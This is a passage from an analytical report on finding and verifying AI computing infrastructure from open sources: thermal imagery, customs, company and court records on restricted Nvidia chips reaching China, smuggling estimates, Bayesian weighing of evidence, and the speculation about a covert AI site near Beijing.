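### Heat from orbit

Thermal satellites can collect some of the same evidence as the flights over Memphis and Southaven without anyone visiting the site. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with a resolution of 3.5 meters and says they can show when cooling equipment and substations become active. At that resolution, an analyst might find that one building on a finished campus is warm while the others are cold. An ordinary image could show that the same campus was complete, but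 blurred fans or parked cars would be less direct evidence of how much of it was running.

SatVu sells these images, and some of its claims are too strong. Clouds block thermal infrared, for example, yet the company promises monitoring "regardless of weather". Heat also varies with the weather and the efficiency of the cooling system, so a warmer building does not necessarily mean more computing.

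Heat does not show what chips are computing, because they give it off whether they are training a language model, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Turbine exhaust is even less informative, because turbines can power any kind of computer.

Information about what compute is used for normally has to come from documents or people, because turbine measurements can't reveal it. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that, in the Southaven case, a US official said in a government filing that the military had used a version of xAI's Grok model in recent attacks against Iran.

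### Sites without exhaust or permits

A data center on the electricity grid emits almost no exhaust locally except when its generators run. The power stations that supply it may be far away and serve thousands of other customers, so an analyst cannot attribute their exhaust to the data center. In Memphis, Colossus 1 gained 150 megawatts of grid power on May 1, 2025, and xAI began removing some of its temporary turbines, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). An analyst tracking only the site's exhaust could have mistaken the switch to grid power for a reduction in computing, though a thermal camera would still have detected warm cooling equipment.

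More sites may soon have their own turbines. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 gas power plants planned for US data centers. Satellites will detect plants with high emissions more easily than plants with good pollution controls.

Investigators often have less evidence outside the United States, because many governments do not publish permits online. Other satellites measure nitrogen dioxide worldwide, and Gauld and colleagues say that similar analysis could use them, but without public permits, an investigator who found a plume would still have to identify the owner of its source. The investigator may have to trace the chips instead, through the companies that bought and shipped them.

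## Tracing AI chips through trade, company and court records

An AI chip is usually sold several times before it is used, and most of those sales leave a record. Nvidia designs most of the chips that the United States tries to keep out of China, and a few companies, such as Dell, Supermicro and HPE, build them into servers. The chips often cost $30,000 or more each, so a buyer of a thousand chips has to account for tens of millions of dollars. When the chips cross a border, someone has to declare them to customs. Smugglers then need to find customers, and dealers in China can advertise because it is legal to sell restricted chips there.

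Each sale makes a chip harder to trace. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server builders, and a single chip is much harder to follow once it is inside a server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Sales figures can also point to the wrong country. TrendForce notes that Singapore accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of its 2025 financial year, while Singapore's government said that goods delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's sales. Many companies pay from Singapore for chips they install elsewhere.

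### Reading a shipment record

A customs record normally gives the date, the sender, the receiver, a description of the goods, their quantity and value, and the countries they left and entered. Data companies sell these records for some countries. To connect a shipment to a chip model and a buyer, an investigator can:

1. Search the descriptions for a chip's name, such as "A100", or for the model number of a server.
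2. Look up which chips that server can hold.
3. Divide the value by the quantity and compare the result with known prices.
4. Look up the receiver in a company register, to see whether it is likely to use the chips, resell them or only transport them.
5. Search for later exports by the same receiver.

The second and third steps also work on invoices. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on Chinese tax invoices. The invoices list 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers that the firm Sharetronic sold to a subsidiary for $92 million, or about $300,000 per server. The Supermicro model number, SYS-821GE-TNHR, doesn't identify the exact chip, but every chip the servers could have held was under US export controls at the time. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes a Chinese county's tender for 48 servers with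 384 Nvidia H200 chips, or eight per server. If Sharetronic's servers also had eight each, it sold about 2,500 chips.

Identifying the buyer is often harder. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, used trade data to follow A100 chips from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Indian companies. It also found that a Mumbai company sent A100s to several firms in Malaysia in 2024, one of which was only a logistics company. In China, the group found a buyer called Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, but it could not identify the supplier and learned little about the buyer beyond an address in Chengdu's high-tech zone. The records therefore show separate parts of a possible route, but they don't show that the same chips travelled all of it.

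Even governments can lose track of where servers end up. In a 2025 fraud case over servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia, a Singaporean minister said his government did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune, 2025).

### Three routes that C4ADS found

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has combined trade data with Chinese government documents and company records. In September 2026, it described three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: purchases by universities, shipments through other Asian countries, and importers with obscure owners (C4ADS, 2026).

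Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often a small part of a large contract, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. Costello (2026) found restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese military purchases too.

The university evidence is weaker than the total suggests. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same investigation, gives four examples:

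| Buyer | What the document lists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Four Nvidia A100s | Awarded |
| Peking University Health Science Centre | Nvidia networking equipment, Dell storage, a Huawei server | Awarded |
| Minzu University of China | A face recognition server | Awarded |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Two Nvidia A800s and ten gaming cards | Not yet awarded |

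Only the academy's purchase is an awarded contract for named Nvidia AI chips. Even that contract does not prove recent smuggling, because the A100 was legal to export to China until October 2022 and a reseller could still have had old stock. Nvidia made the A800 for China and could sell it there until late 2023.

On the second route, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, a little less than the price of one Sharetronic server. At $30,000 per chip, they would have contained about 450 chips in total.

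C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips named in the documents. The 50 shipments may also be unrepresentative, because a careful smuggler would not name a restricted chip on a customs form.

### The gap at Megaspeed

The third route involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, while Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders.

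The company's history makes both statements hard to check. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023, that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by a local man, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but by November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. It has not explained where the money came from.

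Bloomberg used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to estimate that those imports contained at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to the Bloomberg passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of Bloomberg's estimate.

This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because chips that were in storage or arrived after Nvidia's inspections could be in the customs total but not in the site total. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and accounted for all the chips. That statement is hard to reconcile with a count of 86,000 unless the customs estimate was much too high or many of the chips were elsewhere.

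In November 2026, a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) added facts that outsiders could not have found. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, about six months before Bloomberg published Nvidia's assurances. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

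Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A published list of serial numbers and locations would be much better evidence than the difference between Bloomberg's two totals.

On November 23, the United States added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to supply these companies and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department did not say any diversion had occurred. Bot Mutiny also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore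 investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

News reports in late November placed an Nvidia GB300 rack at a Shanghai site with links to Megaspeed. The server maker Gigabyte said the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how it reached China. Such a rack has 72 chips, so it could account for at most 0.14 percent of the 50,000. On December 2, Stanciuc's *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia.

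### Plans for China's western desert

Investigators can also start from the places where buyers plan to install chips. A July 2025 Bloomberg investigation found plans to install roughly 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in Xinjiang and the neighbouring province of Qinghai.

Tenders and project plans from Xinjiang can list specific chip models and quantities. The report carried by LexisNexis describes a tender for a computing hub in Urumqi, the regional capital, with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia gaming cards and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's Ascend 910C. Another project, in Burqin County, would have 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with Nvidia H100s or H200s. An analyst who assumed that every server in Burqin had Nvidia chips would overstate the number of Nvidia servers elevenfold.

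If the builders had obtained all 115,000 chips, the 39 sites would have had more than a third as much restricted compute as appears in all public smuggling allegations through 2025. The Trump administration later allowed sales of H200s to approved Chinese customers, so an H200 in Xinjiang today is weaker evidence of smuggling than one there in mid-2025.

### Orders and deliveries in court records

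Court records can show how much of an order arrived. In a case involving the company Hao Global, a defendant named Hsu admitted in a plea agreement to initially agreeing to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 chips that reached China. Treating the full order as smuggled would have overstated the number of chips about fourfold.

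Lenovo said the buyer had falsified documents and that Lenovo had treated the deal as an ordinary sale within the United States. Its export records would therefore not have helped uncover the scheme.

Prosecutors also leave out names. In the alleged $2.5 billion scheme involving Supermicro servers, they called the Southeast Asian buyer only "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified it as a Bangkok firm, citing unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Alibaba told Reuters that its data centers had never used banned Nvidia chips.

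### From known cases to a total

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It made one estimate from evidence of diversion (chips leaving legal supply chains) and another from evidence of resale (chips on the Chinese market). Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input to produce a range of possible results.

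The diversion estimate starts with 12 alleged cases from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89 percent of the total. The Megaspeed figure is the gap of 50,000 chips converted into H100e, on the assumption that most of the chips are Nvidia's newer and faster B200s.

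Some of these allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China. The researchers therefore assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers had arrived, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. They also assumed that reporting was about 80 percent accurate overall.

The largest uncertainty is the detection rate for smuggled compute. Dividing the observed amount by this rate gives the total. For a round 300,000 H100e, before any correction for false or failed cases, the results are:

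| Assumed detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.2 million |
| 60% | 500,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 |

Taking the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 190,000, and assuming 80 percent accuracy reduces it further to about 150,000. Assuming a detection rate of 25 percent, the total would be about 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

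Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent in the main text, but as 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent in a footnote. The footnote is probably closer to what the researchers used. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, like some of their other inputs, its median is the square root of the product of the two limits. That is 24.5 percent for the range of 10 to 60 percent, which matches the footnote, and 28.3 percent for 10 to 80 percent. The choice of range mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, since a detection rate of 60 percent implies a third more smuggling than a rate of 80 percent.

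In choosing both ranges, the researchers were influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), not by data on chips. They argue that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but a few large cases can greatly change the result. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the known cases come to about 30,000 H100e, and a 25 percent detection rate would have implied a total of 120,000. An analyst working before those two cases became public could have got every other assumption right and still produced an estimate that was far too low.

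### Counting sellers instead of shipments

The resale estimate depends much less on those two cases. It multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, though its reporters spoke to only 25, and the New York Times reported nearly 100 stores, though its reporters spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting.

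Sales per vendor are even less certain, at 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of the 2024 ranges is about 75 vendors selling about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total, but a few very large vendors could make the total much higher. The researchers allowed for larger sales between April and July 2025, when the US restricted Nvidia's H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to turn to smugglers. They also added chips that buyers import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82 percent of the total. Their median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

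Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which may make the result look more certain than it is. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some chips that reporters saw on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Errors in one estimate could therefore affect the other.

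Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, which is too confident given that its own interval leaves a 5 percent chance of a total below 290,000. The estimate is still useful for judging how much smuggling matters, since the median would be roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and the upper limit more than half.

### How other estimates compare

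The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers modelled smuggling through shell companies and through cloud companies set up as fronts.

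They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, used the CNAS estimate as a starting point for one covering 2025. Epoch AI compares both with its own results, in H100e:

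| Period | Earlier estimate (90% interval) | Epoch AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | Combined: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

For the two years combined, Epoch AI's median is 47 percent higher than the earlier median in H100 equivalents but only 23 percent higher in number of chips, so much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the newer B300s, partly because of the Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed imports.

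The overlap between the estimates only modestly supports any of them. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions about vendors could affect all three estimates.

### Chips that import records miss

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them abroad. This is generally legal under the rules Epoch AI describes, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes such chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. An accurate customs record would show that those chips were in Indonesia, but not that their user was in Shanghai. Megaspeed likewise rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba, so even if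 it accounts for every chip, Chinese companies may be using many of them.

Chips made in China don't appear in import records either. Analysts need production or sales figures to estimate how many there are, as they did for Huawei's Horinger campus. Chinese tenders can help show where the chips are going, but the 4,500 Huawei servers in the Urumqi tender, like the Nvidia chips listed with them, may not have arrived.

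False labels are a more direct problem for anyone searching trade data. Chinese dealers told reporters that smugglers relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. Some smugglers have also removed chips from servers after an inspection, so a later count of the servers would not reveal the loss. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers containing about $13 million worth of AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. That is almost the combined value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. The sender had declared the servers as ordinary computer parts, so a search of customs data for Nvidia's product names would have missed them.

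## How reliable the evidence is when combined

The table below rates each method on the five questions an investigator may ask. "Good" means the method alone is usually enough to answer the question, "partial" means it narrows the answer, and "poor" means it is little help. The ratings are rough, and an unusually detailed document can be more useful than its rating suggests.

| Method | Does it exist? | Where? | How large? | Is it running? | Who uses it, and for what? | Typical error |
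|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and records requests | Good | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial | Treating a purchase as use |
| Vendor marketing and archived pages | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Partial | Believing an exaggerated claim |
| Volunteer mapping | Good | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor | Missing devices that every volunteer overlooks |
| Internet scans | Good | Poor | Partial | Good | Poor | Adding up addresses seen on different days |
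| Satellite images | Good for large sites | Good | Partial | Partial | Poor | Misidentifying cooling equipment |
| Permits | Partial | Good | Partial | Poor | Partial | Counting equipment that nobody installs |
| Heat and exhaust | Partial | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Missing sites with clean or distant power |
| Trade, company and court records | Good | Poor | Partial | Poor | Partial | Treating an order, or a gap in the data, as smuggled chips |

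No method is good at showing who uses a system and why. For the other four questions, one method can often supply what another misses. For example, a permit can give an address, and a thermal image can show that the building there is operating. Confidence in the combined evidence should depend on how rare hidden sites are and on whether the methods make the same mistakes.

### Why most flagged sites can be false positives

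Suppose that 1 in 1,000 industrial sites hides AI compute (the base rate). An analyst searches satellite images of 100,000 sites with software that detects 95 percent of the sites hiding compute and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The analyst then checks whether the owners of the flagged sites bought server racks, and finds purchases for 80 percent of the flagged sites that hide compute and 4 percent of those that don't.

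| | Sites hiding AI compute | Ordinary sites | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the software | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Flagged, with a rack purchase | 76 | 40 | 66% |

A flagged site has a 9 percent chance of being real, because the flags include 999 false positives and 95 real sites. Adding the purchase records raises that chance to 66 percent but loses 19 of the real sites, so the combined detection rate is 76 percent.

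The same calculation is quicker with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. For the software it is 95 ÷ 1 = 95, and for the purchase records it is 80 ÷ 4 = 20. Before the search, the odds that a site is real are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 95 and 20 gives odds of 1,900 to 999, or a probability of about 66 percent.

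The base rate depends on how the analyst chose the sites. If a reliable tip had already narrowed the search to places where 1 site in 10 was real, a site flagged by the same software would have a 91 percent chance of being real. The news report that led Epoch AI to Madison County was a tip of this kind.

### When a second sign adds nothing

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose that, instead of finding a purchase record, the analyst reads a newspaper article about the same satellite images. The article is equally likely to appear whether the site is real or a false positive, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 9 percent. If the analyst mistakenly gave the article a ratio of 20, the probability would rise to 66 percent. A second outlet's copy, counted the same way, would raise it to 97 percent.

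Partial overlap is more common and harder to notice. A hospital needs both backup generators and large cooling units, so a building that has one is more likely to have the other. Generators might have a likelihood ratio of 20 among all buildings but only 2 among those the software has already flagged for their cooling units. Finding generators at a flagged building would then raise the probability from 9 percent to 16 percent.

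To measure a likelihood ratio, investigators also need to know how often the sign appears where the suspicion is false. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog about nuclear weapons, made this point about satellite images of tunnels at Chinese airbases. It called for images of conventional airbases as a "control group", because tunnels are weak evidence of nuclear weapons if conventional bases have them too.

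The strength of a piece of evidence can depend heavily on which alternative explanation is considered. Data centers draw a nearly constant amount of power, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. A constant load is therefore good evidence that a building is not an office, but it hardly distinguishes a data center from a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

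### Estimating what nobody has found

Two independent lists can show roughly how many sites are missing from both. Suppose Ana lists 60 data centers and Ben, working separately, lists 50. They find that 30 are on both lists. Ben has found half of Ana's sites, so he has probably found about half of all sites, and the total is about 100:

- Estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together they have found 80 different sites, so about 20 are missing. With lists this short, the 95 percent interval for the total is roughly 84 to 115.

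If Ana and Ben both rely on the news, they will tend to find the same well-publicised sites. If their lists share 45 sites instead of 30, the estimated total falls to 67. Together they have found 65 different sites, so they would conclude that they had missed two. If the true total were 100, they would have missed 35. The formula cannot account for sites that never appear in the news, because neither list could have included them.

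Real lists of data centers have this problem. The Federation of American Scientists describes three of them, Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which all draw on permits, news articles and other open sources. Epoch AI's database relies on similar sources, so an estimate of the total based on the overlap between any two of these lists would probably be too low.

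Lists that cover different places cause the opposite error. Weijers, Veld and Baker compiled 775 data center projects outside the United States, while most of Epoch AI's entries are inside it. Few sites could be on both lists, so the formula would give a total that was far too high. The total would also be too high if researchers failed to recognise one site under two company names. To compare lists fairly, researchers have to use the same countries, dates and minimum size, and match sites by location as well as name.

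Sales data offer another way to estimate what is missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further research would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, though they give no calculation. This method doesn't require a second list or a borrowed detection rate like the one in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. But it counts chips rather than sites, and a chip with a known owner may still be in an unknown building.

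### Open societies and large sites

Investigators find more in countries with public permits, independent newspapers and enforceable records laws. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, with 70 percent confidence. The estimate is probably too low, partly because the underlying data miss Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for themselves.

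Such gaps can distort comparisons between countries as well as totals. Weijers and colleagues found that projects operated by US companies account for 48 percent of the investment in their dataset. If public sources had captured 90 percent of the investment in US-run projects but only 60 percent of the rest, the true US share would be 38 percent. These capture rates are invented, but a difference of that kind is plausible because large US companies often announce their projects and attract press coverage.

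Size causes a similar bias. Large sites are easier to find, so an average of known sites will overstate the size of a typical data center. Researchers can reduce both biases by recording where they searched and how thoroughly. Maps should then label unsearched provinces "not searched" instead of showing them as having no data centers.

### The military complex near Beijing

Speculation about a construction site near Beijing has gone far beyond the evidence. The suggestion that the site might house a secret AI data center seems to have begun with one clause in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, an essay of August 1, 2025. Webster (2025) wrote there that China "may be considering" a vast campus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI, at a complex known as Beijing Military City. Webster also noted that there is little public evidence that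 the Chinese state treats an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat.

Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expanded the clause into a newsletter post, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. The post's description of the site comes from a January 2025 Financial Times report about a suspected command center, not AI.

Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* (2025) reports that the Financial Times had satellite images of deep excavations at a construction site of about 1,500 acres, 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, noted at least 100 cranes across five square kilometers. Visitors would have seen guards and signs forbidding drones and photography, but no military presence.

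The site's purpose is an inference. US officials believed it would be a wartime command center, and military experts thought the pits would hold bunkers. The officials may have had secret evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it. Babiarz described only "possible" underground facilities and wanted more data. UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing* reports that a Taiwanese researcher, Hsu Yen-chi, thought the site was an administrative complex or a large training center. Asia Times notes that the Chinese military already has an underground headquarters in the hills southwest of Beijing.

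Webster further infers that the command center could be a cover for a data center. Webster argues that the site has plenty of space, a military reason for secrecy and a lake that could provide cooling, and that developers prefer to train large models on a single campus. These points bear on whether China could build a data center there, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

The comparison of sizes is also misleading. Webster calls the site far bigger than Hyperion, Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which the post puts at about 92 acres. That figure is probably the floor area of the buildings, since Meta's chief executive said Hyperion would cover almost as much land as Manhattan. In any case, a 1,500-acre site could hold a military headquarters, a training base or a data center, so the area has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

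Better evidence would be something that a large AI data center needs and a command center does not:

| Evidence | Command center only | With a large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Deep excavations, guards, no official announcement | Expected | Expected |
| Power supply of more than 100 megawatts | Unlikely | Expected |
| Rows of large cooling units, or unusually warm lake water | Unlikely | Expected |
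| Purchases of thousands of AI chips for the site | Unlikely | Expected |

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A new substation of that size would be worth investigating. The absence of one would not rule out a cluster that large, because some naval reactors generate as much power and an operator could hide one. Nearly all of that power would still become heat, and a lake used for cooling would get warmer. A small cluster inside a command center might leave none of these signs.

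Webster reports that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and adds that a covert programme would try to conceal any evidence. Possible concealment means the suspicion could still be true, but it is not a reason to believe it. If a hidden data center would leave no public sign 80 percent of the time, and a site without one would show none 99 percent of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. Someone who initially saw a 5 percent chance of a hidden data center should lower that to about 4 percent.

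Repetition made the original Financial Times report look better supported than it was. The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing* carried an Indian news agency's summary of a Taiwan News article and never mentioned the Financial Times, so a reader could mistake it for separate confirmation. Newsweek Japan's *【衛星写真】建設のタイムラプス映像* (2025) reproduced a satellite time-lapse posted by Brady Africk, which provided a second look at the construction, but its account of the site's purpose came from the first report and US officials.

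Copying also introduced mistakes. UNN gave the area as more than 60 hectares, about a tenth of the correct figure. Jorge's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China's Military Ambitions* gave it as 3,700 acres and put the cranes in a "two-square-foot area", perhaps a garbled conversion of five square kilometers into two square miles. It also left out Babiarz's qualifier "possible" and described underground facilities connected by hidden passages.

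Satellite images had already led to an exaggerated story about China in 2006. The Federation of American Scientists and another nonprofit published new images of a Chinese submarine base in a cave. The Washington Times ran the headline "Commercial photos show Chinese nuke buildup", but the cave and the submarines had existed for nearly three decades.

### Deliberate deception

An operator can remove records, mislabel goods or buildings, or forge documents and images. Removing a record is easy and usually leaves a gap that could have an innocent cause. Forgery is more dangerous because investigators can mistake a convincing one for strong evidence.

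The possibility of forgery limits how much any one document can prove. If hoaxers would produce a convincing fake contract in 2 percent of cases where the suspicion was false, the likelihood ratio of such a contract can be no higher than 50, however detailed it is. Finding the same contract on a government website and in the supplier's accounts would help, because a forger would have to get the fake into both places.

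Cross-checking records makes deception harder because different people keep them. Falsifying a customs label takes only a few words, but hiding a data center might also require a false land record, a false explanation for the power supply and a building that looks ordinary from above. If each of these four deceptions independently had an 80 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only 41 percent of the time. Checking four databases that copy the same register would not make deception harder in this way.

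A contradiction between sources justifies looking further but doesn't prove deception. UNN's figure for the Beijing site, for example, was wrong by a factor of ten, presumably by accident.

Images need a traceable origin too. Webster's newsletter includes a picture of excavators at the Beijing site, with a caption saying ChatGPT generated it. Anyone who saw a copy without the caption could mistake it for a photograph. The usual checks are to find the earliest copy of an image and to compare the image with one taken by another satellite company at about the same time. But Cheng and Morris note in *China 5* that companies restrict images of sensitive areas and delay their release, so the comparison may have to wait.

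### AI tools in investigations

AI can search more images and documents than people can review, and several Chinese firms now sell intelligence tools built on open data. Cheng and Morris say private companies can use commercial satellite images and AI to produce military intelligence in almost real time. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US officials and experts disagree about whether the tools are a real threat and whether US adversaries are using them. A vendor may demonstrate only its tool's successes, so a buyer needs error rates from an independent test.

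A single accuracy figure can hide an important weakness. Joshua Clymer's data center classifier, for example, found all the large sites in its sample but none of the four small ones. Its overall detection rate would be 71 percent if the sample had ten large sites and 96 percent if it had 100, despite missing all four small sites in both cases. Results should therefore be reported separately by size, and ideally by country.

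Researchers who use software to search documents need to test how much it missed. Suppose an AI tool reads procurement notices, correctly marks 400 as relevant and rejects 10,000. A researcher reads 300 of the rejected notices, chosen at random, and finds three that are relevant. This suggests that the tool missed about 100 relevant notices and found 400 of about 500, a detection rate of 80 percent. Because the estimate depends on only three notices, the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 95 percent.

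When an AI model guesses where a photograph was taken (geolocation), an investigator can check the guess against the buildings and roads at that place. If someone makes that check, a wrong guess mainly wastes time. A fair test of the model should use unpublished photographs, since its training data may include famous ones with their captions. The test should also count how often the model gives wrong answers with high confidence, because people are most likely to accept those unchecked.

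Two investigators who ask the same model are not independent sources, because both may get the same wrong answer from it. Similarly, Amnesty's volunteers could agree on a wrong count because they all overlooked the same camera.

### Stating confidence and correcting mistakes

Readers should judge the reliability of each fact about a site separately. For example, Epoch AI's entry for Google's Omaha data center labels the user "speculative", so a reader can rely on the location without being equally confident about the user.

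For quantities, a range is more useful than a word such as "likely", because others can test it later. For example, if operators disclosed the IT power of 50 sites, about ten of Epoch AI's estimates should fall outside its 80 percent margin. The margin would be too narrow if 25 fell outside it and too wide if none did.

An estimate's range covers only the errors its authors considered. Weijers and colleagues call their result an "initial estimate" because it relies on public data. Readers need such a warning beside the number because a range calculated from the 775 projects alone would not account for projects missing from the dataset.

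A useful correction gives the old value, the new value, the date and the reason. The reason matters because the same mistake may affect other sites. After revising the chip types at Huawei's Wuhu site, for example, Epoch AI had grounds to check its other estimates for Huawei. Corrections rarely reach every copy of an estimate, so a writer who quotes an estimate should include its date.

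## What open sources could verify in an AI agreement

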